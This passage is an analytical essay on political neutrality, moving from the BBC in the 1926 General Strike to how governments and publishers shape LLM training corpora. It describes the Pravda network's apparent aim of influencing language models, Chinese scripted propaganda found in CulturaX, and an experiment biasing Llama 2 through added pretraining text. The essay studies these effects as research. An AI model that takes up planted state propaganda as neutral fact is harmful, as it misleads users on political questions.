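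The third premise is the weak one because it relies on a baseline in which the bystander steps in. Raz, whose example of Uruguay and the war between Somalia and Ethiopia also depended on the choice of baseline, thought there were always several baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one. Iwasa reports that the legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied by basing the choice on what the parties could rationally expect. If neither country was counting on supplies from Uruguay, Uruguay hinders neither by selling nothing. Iwasa answers that rational people may expect different things in the same circumstances. The strike supports him, since Churchill and Wilkinson expected quite different things of the BBC. Sadurski's test should work better for roles with long-settled rules, such as a referee's.

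The first premise can fail too. The TUC had tried to close down the whole press, including friendly papers, because it expected to gain control over propaganda. According to Wood, it later concluded that the closure had intensified feeling against it. It was also unclear which side was stronger, since some three million workers were out and the strike itself would more or less decide that.

*Rethinking neutrality* (Watson, 2021) offers a definition that would let such cases be judged individually. People act non-neutrally if they intend to help or hinder one party more than another, or if they believe their action is substantially likely to do so. By this definition, an editor who drops a story about a strike because she knows this will make the strike fail is not neutral. If she has no idea whom dropping the story will help, she is neutral even if the strike then collapses. The inaction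 argument therefore shows only that silence is sometimes non-neutral.

### What nobody can check

The remaining argument is about evidence:

1. To establish that someone was neutral, one must establish either what they intended or what effect they had.
2. Nobody can fully discern another person's intentions.
3. The effects of an action are uncertain.
4. Therefore nobody can establish that someone was neutral.

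Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would be about what people can know. A juror may be perfectly neutral but unable to prove it. Fisher and colleagues specify that evaluating neutrality is impossible here, but they include the point among their reasons for calling neutrality itself impossible, where it doesn't belong.

The first premise also leaves out treatment. A listener in 1926 with a notebook and a clock could have counted how many minutes ministers and the unions each got, without knowing anything about Reith's motives or the course of public opinion. Churchill and Wilkinson disagreed about what looked neutral, but they would have counted the same number of minutes. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same researchers, calls neutrality inherently subjective because what seems neutral to one person may seem biased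 to another, but such disagreement doesn't prevent people from measuring treatment.

The premises about intentions and effects require more certainty than people usually do. Courts regularly infer intent from letters and conduct, and are sometimes wrong. Researchers can estimate effects by experiment. Suppose they randomly assign 20,000 people to hear one of two bulletins about a strike, and half of each group then supports the strikers. With 95% confidence, they could rule out a difference of more than about 1.4 percentage points in the bulletins' effects on support. They could not show that the difference is exactly zero, and they would learn nothing about how people will vote ten years later. The argument rules out proof of perfect neutrality in aim or effect, but not good evidence that someone came close to it.

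### More or less neutral

Fisher and colleagues propose a set of techniques for approximating neutrality. They justify this by citing a book in which Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa, however, describes the same book as an argument that "we can neither achieve nor even approximate" neutrality.

The two readings are probably compatible. Once we fix two parties and a baseline, a country that sells one side 10 rifles and the other 11 is closer to neutral than one that sells them 10 and 1,000. Raz's doubts were about neutrality as a principle for the state, covering everything that matters to a good life, where he thought no baseline was better than its competitors. According to the British Academy's memoir of Raz, he rejected attempts to found political philosophy on neutrality about human values. Koppelman (2004), in *The Fluidity of Neutrality*, reads him as implicitly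 accepting that more modest forms of neutrality are sometimes appropriate. Fisher and colleagues can therefore use the point that neutrality comes in degrees, but only if they first say which parties and which baseline they mean.

Smith thinks talk of degrees of neutrality is seriously misleading. A teacher can sensibly tell a pupil to draw as straight a line as possible, though nobody can draw a perfectly straight one, but it makes no sense to ask for as square a circle as possible. Smith regards religious neutrality as a square circle, because any account of how the state should deal with religion has to start from somebody's beliefs.

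This is a good objection to neutrality towards every position at once. It has less force against neutrality between two named parties, which is hard to achieve exactly but can be approximated. Koppelman agrees that neutrality fails at the most abstract level but still finds it valuable, and compares it with fairness. Every way of distributing things is unfair in some respect, yet nobody concludes that complaints of unfairness deserve no weight.

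A pupil told to draw a square circle could defend handing in a square with rounded corners, since it is rounder than a square and squarer than a circle. But making it rounder also makes it less square. Neutrality can involve a similar trade-off, such as between equal time and an equal settlement. Suppose a mediator has an hour with two parties and knows what settlement each division of the time will produce. If each party gets 30 minutes, the stronger one receives 80% of the disputed money. If the weaker party gets 45 minutes, the stronger party's share falls to 60%. If the stronger party gets 45 minutes, its share rises to 90%.

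If an even split is the baseline, the last plan is less neutral than equal time in both treatment and effect, so the mediator can use the ideal of neutrality to reject it, even if that ideal is unreachable. The ideal doesn't determine which of the other two plans is better, because equal time is more neutral in treatment and giving the weaker party 45 minutes is more neutral in effect. To decide, the mediator has to ask why neutrality seemed worth having. The encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political* makes the same point about states, arguing that whether neutrality concerns reasons or consequences must depend on the deeper values behind it. People disagree about those values too.

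### What Reith could have said

If Reith had given MacDonald as much airtime as the prime minister got, he could have truthfully told listeners that the BBC had given the government and the Labour Party equal time, and none of the four arguments would refute that statement.

Reith still could not have called the BBC neutral without qualification. The Communist Party, which warned the miners in its strike bulletin not to retreat from their minimum demands, would have had no airtime. Churchill would have denied that the elected government was merely one of two parties to the dispute. Here the self-undermining argument succeeds, because no broadcasting policy could have rested on reasons that MacDonald, Churchill and the communists all accepted. Reith also could not have promised to leave the strike's chances unchanged without saying whether he was comparing them with broadcasts by both leaders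 or silence from both.

A chatbot developer can make the same kind of limited claim as Reith, such as that its model writes equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage. This claim specifies the rival positions and the sense in which the model is neutral between them, and outsiders can test it. A general claim that the model is politically neutral specifies neither. If it means that the model is neutral towards every position in every respect, it would be false of any model or person.

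## How institutions shape the text that models learn from

A model can write equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage only if it has learned to argue both sides well. Institutions affect how much good writing each side has in the training corpus. They can produce text in bulk, make many outlets use the same wording, suppress what rivals write, refuse to let crawlers copy their pages, or choose which pages go into the corpus. Governments and publishers did most of these things long before anyone trained a language model.

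### Volume and wording

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that mostly republish posts from Telegram channels, in many languages. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, counts more than 5.8 million articles published on 87 sites since 2014. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that campaigns against disinformation, estimates that the network publishes at least 3 million a year. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the network's operators almost certainly want to influence language models, and an audit found the network's pages in Common Crawl.

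Those pages must still pass the developers' filters. Olmo 3's developers had 9.7 billion documents left after removing duplicates. If all 5.8 million articles were among them, the articles would make up only 0.06% of the total. But they could still be most of what a corpus contains about an invented scandal that nobody else covers. Removing near-copies would not help much against translations, because the French and German versions of a story share few words.

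A government can also get its own text into newspapers it doesn't run. In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied what they call scripted propaganda, government-written articles that newspapers have to reprint with light changes. They looked for similar articles that appeared on the same day in at least 10 of 46 newspapers, and checked this pattern against leaked government directives. Weather reports and soccer results rarely show the same pattern.

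*Speaking with One Voice*, a research summary from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that the share of scripted articles in Communist Party newspapers rose from 6.1% in 2012 to 7.8% in 2022. On front pages, the share rose from 6.7% in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021. In early January 2020, more than 700 newspapers together published fewer than 50 articles a day about the new coronavirus, nearly all of them scripted.

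Such articles are state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates, wherever it is republished. A developer who blocks the government's own websites will miss the copies in commercial papers. Many of the articles also look harmless. For example, one script from May 2012 was a factual report on heavy rain and the disaster response.

### Suppressing rivals

China has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) cites an estimate that the block reduced the site's traffic by about 3 million page views a day. Research on an earlier block in 2005 found that people outside mainland China also contributed less afterwards, because they had fewer readers.

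Baidu Baike, the permitted alternative to Chinese Wikipedia, had grown to 16 million entries by 2019, 16 times as many. Baidu reviews every edit before publication, and on sensitive subjects it accepts only government outlets as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page about the "June Fourth Movement", the 1989 protests, the site returned an error.

Developers with no interest in censorship may still want the larger encyclopedia. The *YuLan* (2024) team trained its open model on Baidu's encyclopedia as well as Wikipedia to give it more knowledge of Chinese language and culture. Baidu blocks crawlers, so the team used a copy that someone else had made in 2020.

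In 2023, the founders of Ruwiki copied Russian Wikipedia and began editing it to comply with Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compares 1.9 million pages on the two sites. Ruwiki's editors, who worked mostly in office hours, had changed 1.75% of the pages, but those pages attract 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's views. Another 0.92% were unavailable. About 44% of the changes reassigned territory, dealt with sanctions or changed the words used for Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

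Ruwiki's founder has announced plans to train language models on it. Other developers might pick up its changes by accident. If they kept only the newest of several near-copies, as Olmo 3's developers did with English text, their corpus could end up with Ruwiki's article on Crimea instead of Wikipedia's because Ruwiki's was crawled later.

### Who lets crawlers in

Publishers can keep their writing out of a corpus with a paywall or a robots.txt file. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,179 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable with 493 it considers sources of misinformation. They found that 60.0% of the reliable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reliable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

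Between 40% and 50% of the reliable sites block Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. Suppose a corpus builder starts with 100 sites of each kind, all publishing the same amount of text, and 45 of the reliable sites and 5 of the misinformation sites block the crawler. That leaves 55 reliable sites and 95 misinformation sites, so the share of text from misinformation sites rises from 50% to 63% even though they haven't published any more of it.

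Reliable sites also tend to be more popular, so they may refuse crawlers more often because they have the staff to manage them. Their refusals change the corpus whatever the reason. But the study provides little evidence about differences between left and right, because its reliable group excluded strongly partisan sites, even accurate ones.

### State media in 136 countries

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted state media in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public pretraining corpora made from Common Crawl. They define state media as outlets that a national government owns, runs or heavily influences, which includes both the BBC and Russia's RT. They took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, which grades outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control, and extracted every page from those outlets' web addresses.

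The resulting set has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Many are repeats, because FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Counting each web address once leaves 58 million. The number of English articles falls from 79 million to 21 million, so a model trained on the whole English corpus would process each article almost four times on average.

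Li and colleagues divided state media outlets into editorially controlled ones, such as RT, and independent ones, such as the BBC. Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Out of every 100,000 English pages, controlled outlets supplied about 140 in 2013 and 177 in 2025, while independent outlets went from about 220 to 11.

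The share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose in two steps. In late 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. From 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. At the end of 2023 the controlled share was about 70%. If independent outlets then withdrew 250 of their 300 pages in every 1,000, that share would rise to 93% even if controlled outlets published nothing new.

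Li and colleagues infer from these page counts that independent publishers had begun refusing crawlers. They did not confirm this for each outlet, and changes in how Common Crawl chooses pages could also have affected the counts. But the timing fits the rise in refusals that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured, and the BBC is among the publishers that have opted out.

The 93% figure also depends on which outlets count as controlled. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year, so a Voice of America story from 2013 counts as controlled. This affects the controlled share because the United States has 15.7 million English state media pages, more than any other country, and 58.3% of them are now labeled controlled. With the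 2022 labels, the controlled share rises nearly as much, from 33% to 82%, but is 11 points lower in 2025.

State media supply a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. In FineWeb-2, which covers crawls up to mid-2024, they supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. The Māori share was 6.8%, all from independent broadcasters. A high share can therefore mean that governments dominate what people write in a language, or that a public broadcaster is one of the few organisations publishing in it.

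For Chinese the figure is only 0.2%, because there is so much other Chinese text. It leaves out scripts on websites missing from the list of state outlets, so it understates how much Chinese text the government coordinates. All these percentages are shares of all pages, including shops and recipes, so state media's share of news pages must be higher. News matters more when a model retrieves documents, and Li and colleagues found that retrieval can shift a model's answers on territorial disputes.

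### What corpus builders keep

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that one standard set of filters left 13% of the text in a small sample of Common Crawl. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that filters trained to prefer text like Wikipedia and OpenWebText (pages linked to by Reddit users) tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. This can shift the politics of the corpus where such areas vote differently from the rest of the country.

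Ceron and colleagues measured the political content of the corpora behind Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They randomly sampled English documents from the main pretraining corpus and from a smaller, more selective one that the developers used late in pretraining. They also took documents from two post-training datasets, one of sample conversations and one of paired answers. A language model then labeled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

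| Data | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining corpus | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
| Late pretraining corpus | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| Sample conversations | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| Paired answers | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

The labels are imperfect. The model's macro-F1 score, which penalises both missed documents and false alarms, was 71% on hand-labelled news articles. Errors matter most where political documents are rare. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of the neutral sample conversations as left-leaning, that would account for about 1,900 of the 2,863. The roughly three-to-one ratio in pretraining is more reliable, though a better classifier could change it too.

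Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also come from different kinds of source. Ceron and colleagues looked at the 25 largest sources in each pretraining corpus. Leading news outlets among them supplied 11% of left-leaning documents and 7% of right-leaning ones in the main corpus, and 14% and 1% in the more selective corpus. The Guardian and HuffPost were major sources on the left, while the right-leaning documents in the selective corpus came almost entirely from blogs and sites such as Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. A model trained on this text would therefore learn left-leaning views from professional journalism more often than right-leaning ones.

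A three-to-one ratio is a tilt compared with equal numbers, but it might match what people publish online. Possible causes include who writes, which sites refuse crawlers and what the filters remove, and Ceron and colleagues' counts can't separate their effects.

They also compared the documents with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. For each issue they counted the documents in favour, *S*, and against, *O*, and calculated (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), which runs from −1 to 1. With 300 documents for a policy and 100 against, the score is 0.5. The scores correlated strongly with the models' stances, at 0.90 on average. Before post-training, the model's stances already had a correlation of 0.88 with the scores for the main pretraining corpus, which fits the similar lean they found in Olmo 3 at that stage. A correlation across eight issues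 in one family of models cannot show that the documents caused the stances.

### Cleaning Russian text in Latvia

A developer who knows that a government has shaped part of the corpus can try to remove that influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for an open model covering 34 European languages. The team first removed websites on blacklists of domains linked to propaganda and disinformation, citing the work of Latvia's media regulator. The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so the team used a program to sort it into 200 clusters of documents with shared words. They then deleted clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

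Evidence suggests that the blacklists alone would not have been enough. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for support of Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist of known outlets missed most of the documents that supported these narratives, because the narratives also appear on mainstream sites. Judging each document separately is also difficult. The best language model tested had an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect, and the smaller models often misclassified documents that only discussed a narrative as endorsing it.

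Tilde's method avoids that judgement by deleting whole subjects, but it cannot distinguish Kremlin propaganda from Russian journalism against the war, or a tirade about gay people from a gay Russian's account of his own life. Anyone who wrote about these subjects in Russian, including many Ukrainians and Latvians, risked having their text removed, while people who wrote about them in Latvian did not face the same filter. In terms of neutrality, the rule treats languages unequally, although Tilde could reply that no other government was flooding the corpus in the same way.

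Keeping the text would also have let an institution shape the corpus, because the Russian state had already influenced how much of that text existed. Tilde replaced some of that influence with its own judgement and that of European regulators. The corpus is still institutionally shaped, though someone who trusts those institutions more than the Kremlin will see it as an improvement.

### Power without a censor

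Tilde's staff and China's censors know that they are removing text. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky argue that US news media serve powerful interests without anyone having to censor them. Their "propaganda model" attributes this to five filters. Wealthy, profit-seeking owners control the main outlets. Advertisers provide most of the revenue. Reporters depend on governments and businesses for a cheap, steady supply of information. Organised complaints, or "flak", deter outlets from running some stories. Journalists also share a dominant ideology, which in 1988 was anticommunism. The model allows that a reporter who quotes the labour ministry on unemployment because it publishes figures every month may feel free.

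Herman and Chomsky tested their propaganda model by comparing news coverage of similar events. By their count, the *New York Times* ran 78 articles on Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest murdered by the Polish secret police in 1984, and a combined 57 on 100 church people murdered in Latin American countries friendly to the United States.

The main objection is that the five filters may not have caused these patterns. The trial of Popiełuszko's killers, for example, gave reporters something new to write about. The propaganda model is also hard to refute if its defenders can explain critical coverage of a war as a quarrel within the elite. The media scholar Daniel Hallin argued that the model neglects journalists' professional norms. Herman replied that these norms are part of the problem, because they lead reporters to rely on official sources. If he was right, training data could contain equal numbers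 of left-leaning and right-leaning documents and still be biased, because it would lack the views that neither side's newspapers print.

Better newspapers might not fill the gap that the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She defines hermeneutical injustice as what people suffer when prejudice against their group has left society without the concepts to make sense of an important part of their experience. Her central example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly groped her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she could not explain why she had left, so she gave "personal reasons" and lost her claim. She and other women later chose the name "sexual harassment". A language model trained only on earlier text could not have learned the phrase, however carefully its developers selected their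 sources.

Critics, including the philosophers Rebecca Mason and Gaile Pohlhaus, object that Fricker treats society as having one shared stock of concepts. They argue that marginalised people often understand their own experience well enough, but more powerful people haven't learned their concepts or refuse to use them. Fricker could answer that Wood still needed words the benefits office would recognise. The difference matters for a corpus because developers can do nothing if nobody has written the words down, but if a small community has been using them for years, a crawler or quality filter may have excluded them.

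The philosopher of science Helen Longino explains how institutions can improve knowledge. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that evidence supports a theory only when combined with background assumptions, which can include political values. For example, an economist who credits a tax cut with lowering unemployment must assume something about what would have happened without the cut. People rarely notice their own assumptions, but critics who don't share them often do. Longino therefore considers a community more objective if it has public forums for criticism, changes its views in response, holds to shared standards and lets qualified people criticise on equal terms.

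By this measure, heavy shaping can be good. Wikipedia and Baidu Baike both have sourcing rules and editors who delete text that breaks them. But a Wikipedia editor can publicly challenge an article on a national leader and cite foreign newspapers, whereas a Baidu editor needs approval first and can cite only government media. Longino's conditions give a reason to trust Wikipedia more on national leaders, even though its editors are not representative of the world's population.

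The main objection to Longino's conditions is that they seem to require a hearing for people with terrible values or bad motives. The philosopher Kristen Intemann has pointed out that if diversity of values makes science more objective, a community without sexist scientists would apparently have a reason to want some. Tobacco companies exploited such openness by paying for research to prolong doubt about the harms of smoking. Longino can reply that dissenters also have to respond to criticism, and that they lose their claim to attention if they keep repeating points that others have answered. But someone has to decide when a point has been answered, and that is often the institution the dissenters accuse of bias.

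## Evidence that shaped text changes what models say

A corpus can contain a lot of government text without changing a model's answers much, because other text may outweigh it or post-training may remove its effect. Researchers therefore have to study the answers as well as the corpus. The Associated Press reports in *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) that when one team asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, it answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy.

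In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that governments' control of the media already influences commercial models through their training data. They report six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. The team included several of the researchers who had earlier identified China's scripted newspaper articles.

### Scripted text in a corpus and in commercial models

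The first study searched for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public corpus made from Common Crawl with about 189 million Chinese documents. The researchers compared these documents with the roughly 530,000 scripted newspaper articles from their earlier work and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and shows officially approved news.

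Web pages often copy part of an article and surround it with other material, so the researchers compared runs of five words. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 0 for two documents with no five-word run in common and 1 for identical documents. The threshold for a match was 0.2, which is the score for two pages that each contain 500 different runs and share 100 of them. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought that 86% of the pairs involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other thought that 95% did.

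About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer and the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Many of the matches are partial, and some are stock official phrases that an office might use about an unrelated meeting.

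Waight and colleagues note that the 3.1 million documents matching state-coordinated media are about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only counts Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for copies of Wikipedia's text, state-coordinated media had 12 times as many matches as Wikipedia.

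OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and about as many phrases typical of the other text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's ending nearly matched the real one. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases from the other text.

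The researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, so the models had probably seen them in training rather than simply guessed them. They may have seen them somewhere other than a government page, and the test doesn't measure whether the phrases influence a model's other answers.

### Adding scripted news to a model

In the third study, the researchers changed the training data themselves. They started with Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set was scripted news. The second was unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, chosen to resemble the scripted articles in topic, date and length. The third was a random sample of other Chinese pages from CulturaX.

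Researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave each copy the same post-training in English. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had received only the post-training. After 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answer in Chinese was more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

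The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, though by less, so some of the rise came from training on more Chinese text of any kind. The effect of the scripting itself is the gap between the scripted set and the other two, which is smaller than the gap between 80% and 50%. The models' answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 documents show how much the sets' effects differed.

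| Extra training text | Answer, in Chinese |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Other Chinese web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a socialist democracy |

The scripted articles also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles, followed by Japanese and then Korean. If commercial models work the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable when the question is in Chinese. The later studies test this prediction.

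This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers controlled the model's training text, so it gives the best evidence that scripted text can cause a change. It is much weaker evidence of how large the change would be in a commercial model. One of *Nature*'s referees objected that the experiment trained a small model on almost nothing but propaganda, whereas companies use enormous corpora that mix official text with neutral and critical text. Waight and colleagues accept that they do not know how closely they imitated commercial training. They add that their model was trained on the scripted articles late in the process, and that late text probably has more influence than early text.

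The referee is probably right that the same articles would have less effect in a commercial corpus, but their overall share of 1.64% may understate their influence. A model's answer about China's leaders draws on text about those leaders, and for some related keywords, nearly a quarter of the CulturaX documents containing the keyword matched state-coordinated media.

### The same question in two languages

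In the fourth study, researchers asked commercial models about political leaders, institutions and systems, in both Chinese and English. In the preregistered first part, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. One answer in each pair was translated so that both appeared in the same language and the assistants could not see which had come from the Chinese question. They picked the answer to the Chinese question as the more favourable one 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is close to guessing.

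The assistants had to choose even when they saw no difference. Suppose a fraction *d* of the pairs differed clearly, always in favour of the Chinese question, and the assistants guessed on the rest. They would then have picked the answer to the Chinese question in a share *d* + (1 − *d*)/2 of cases, which equals 0.753 when *d* ≈ 0.51. So the result is compatible with about half of the pairs being indistinguishable, and it does not show how large the difference was in the other half.

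In the second part, language models judged the answers, which let the researchers test more models and countries. The answer to the Chinese question was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Three people labelled a sample of the same pairs, and correcting the results with their labels made little difference.

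Asking in Chinese also tended to produce more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models. It had no consistent effect on answers about Britain or the United States. This pattern might come from Chinese state media, which often defend friendly authoritarian governments. A general tendency to be polite in Chinese would not produce it.

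Researchers write more pointed questions than most users do, so the fifth study used 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again the models were more favourable in Chinese. Waight and colleagues also looked at the political requests that Chinese speakers made in WildChat. Half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% asked for information or an opinion. Any slant in this writing could reach teachers and colleagues who did not use ChatGPT themselves.

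All these comparisons are between languages, so they cannot show which answer is more accurate, or whether the Chinese text raised one answer or the English text lowered the other.

### Thirty-seven countries

If media control explains the difference between Chinese and English, other countries that restrict their press should show the same pattern. The sixth study looked at 37 countries, such as Japan, Poland and Vietnam, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. In these languages, most of the news about the country's politics should come from its own media. Spanish would not qualify, because the government of one Spanish-speaking country has little control over newspapers in the others.

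The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions on each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual score from Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly less so. The differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders, particularly with the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

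The four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet) dated from 2024 or earlier, and companies had replaced all of them by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers repeated three of the studies on newer models for a companion website. One of the researchers, Messing (2026), reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how favourably models lean in the national language. Every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed state-coordinated phrases much more often than the old ones.

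A correlation of −0.89 is very strong. Squaring it gives 0.79, so a straight-line fit to the press freedom scores would account for about 79% of the variation between countries. But each country's figure is an average over many questions, which smooths out most of the noise, so press freedom would predict individual answers much less well. The correlation also doesn't measure how steep the line is, which is how much a country's figure changes with press freedom.

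The website's page *Cross-National Audit* lists nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. A panel of six models judged the answers of seven of them, which reduces the influence of any single judge. The replication left out questions that a model refused, whereas the original study judged refusals like any other answer. This matters most for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6% of the questions, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5. If it refused the most sensitive questions, the remaining ones may give a misleading picture of its political lean.

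### Other explanations

People may write warmly about their own country without state propaganda, and this national sentiment could make models' answers about China more favourable in Chinese. It should then also make answers about Norway more favourable in Norwegian, but the sixth study found no such pattern in countries with a free press. National sentiment could still be part of the explanation in China, since nobody can observe what Chinese writers would publish without censorship.

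Countries with little press freedom are often poorer, and models have less text to learn from in many of their languages. Models may give vaguer and more polite answers in languages they handle badly. That should affect answers about any country, but when Waight and colleagues asked about China and the United States in the same languages, the link with press freedom disappeared. They also used Spanish and then Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, in case English-language media were especially harsh on authoritarian countries. The pattern held except for Claude Sonnet when the comparison was Chinese.

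These checks cannot rule out every difference between languages. In a small language where few people blog about politics, ministry websites could make up most of the text about the government even without censorship, and the model would then learn the government's view.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that outsiders do not know what companies train their models on or how they post-train them in each language. A company might use different raters for Vietnamese and Swedish, or make its model more cautious in languages spoken under strict speech laws. Differences between companies show that the language of the question is not the only factor. When the researchers compared answers in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1's were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the questions. DeepSeek's training data may differ from OpenAI's, but DeepSeek also operates under Chinese regulation, and the comparison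 cannot separate the effects of the two. Messing found that, of nine models, the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese.

The third study establishes a cause in an artificial setting, while the fourth, fifth and sixth find the expected pattern in real products without establishing its cause. Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive, but that media control best explains all six together. This seems right, because each rival explanation accounts for only some of the results. For example, scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on the same topics. National sentiment cannot explain that difference, and neither can different post-training in different languages, since every copy of Llama 2 received the same post-training.

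The studies do not show how much of the difference between languages comes from media control. A company could find out by training two large models that differed only in whether their training data contained state-coordinated media, but university researchers cannot afford to.

### Vaccine schedules

Text that isn't propaganda can also have this kind of influence. In a supplement to the paper, Waight and colleagues looked at childhood vaccination schedules, which health authorities publish in standard wording and many other websites repeat. They collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries, each giving the age for one dose of one vaccine. Then they asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language but without naming the country, how many months old a child should be for that dose.

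The models most often gave the age recommended in the United States, whatever the language. When the country's own recommendation for a dose differed from the American one, Claude Opus still gave the American age 50.8% of the time and GPT-4 68.8%. A parent who asked in Japanese could therefore easily get an American schedule.

National health authorities also had some influence, and more where their country had a larger share of the language's speakers. For doses that differed from the American schedule, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o would give the age on the country's own schedule 8% of the time if the country had 60% of the language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time if it had 98%. Both rates are low, but the test was demanding because the model had to give the exact month.

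The researchers suggest that an institution has most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Health authorities can meet these conditions just as propaganda departments can. The American schedule shows that an institution can have a lot of influence without meeting the third condition, presumably because there is so much English text.

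### What models look up

With retrieval, researchers can establish causes without training a model, by giving the same model different documents and seeing whether its answer changes. Li and colleagues did this with 251 disputed territories. They asked a model which country each territory belongs to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it, such as Russian and Ukrainian for Crimea.

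The models received state media articles either in English, written mainly for foreigners, or in the outlets' own languages. The articles came either from only the country whose language the question was in or from all the countries with a claim. With four models, this made 16 combinations. Compared with no retrieval, state media made the models' English answers agree with Wikipedia less often in eight combinations, more often in two, and about as often in the other six.

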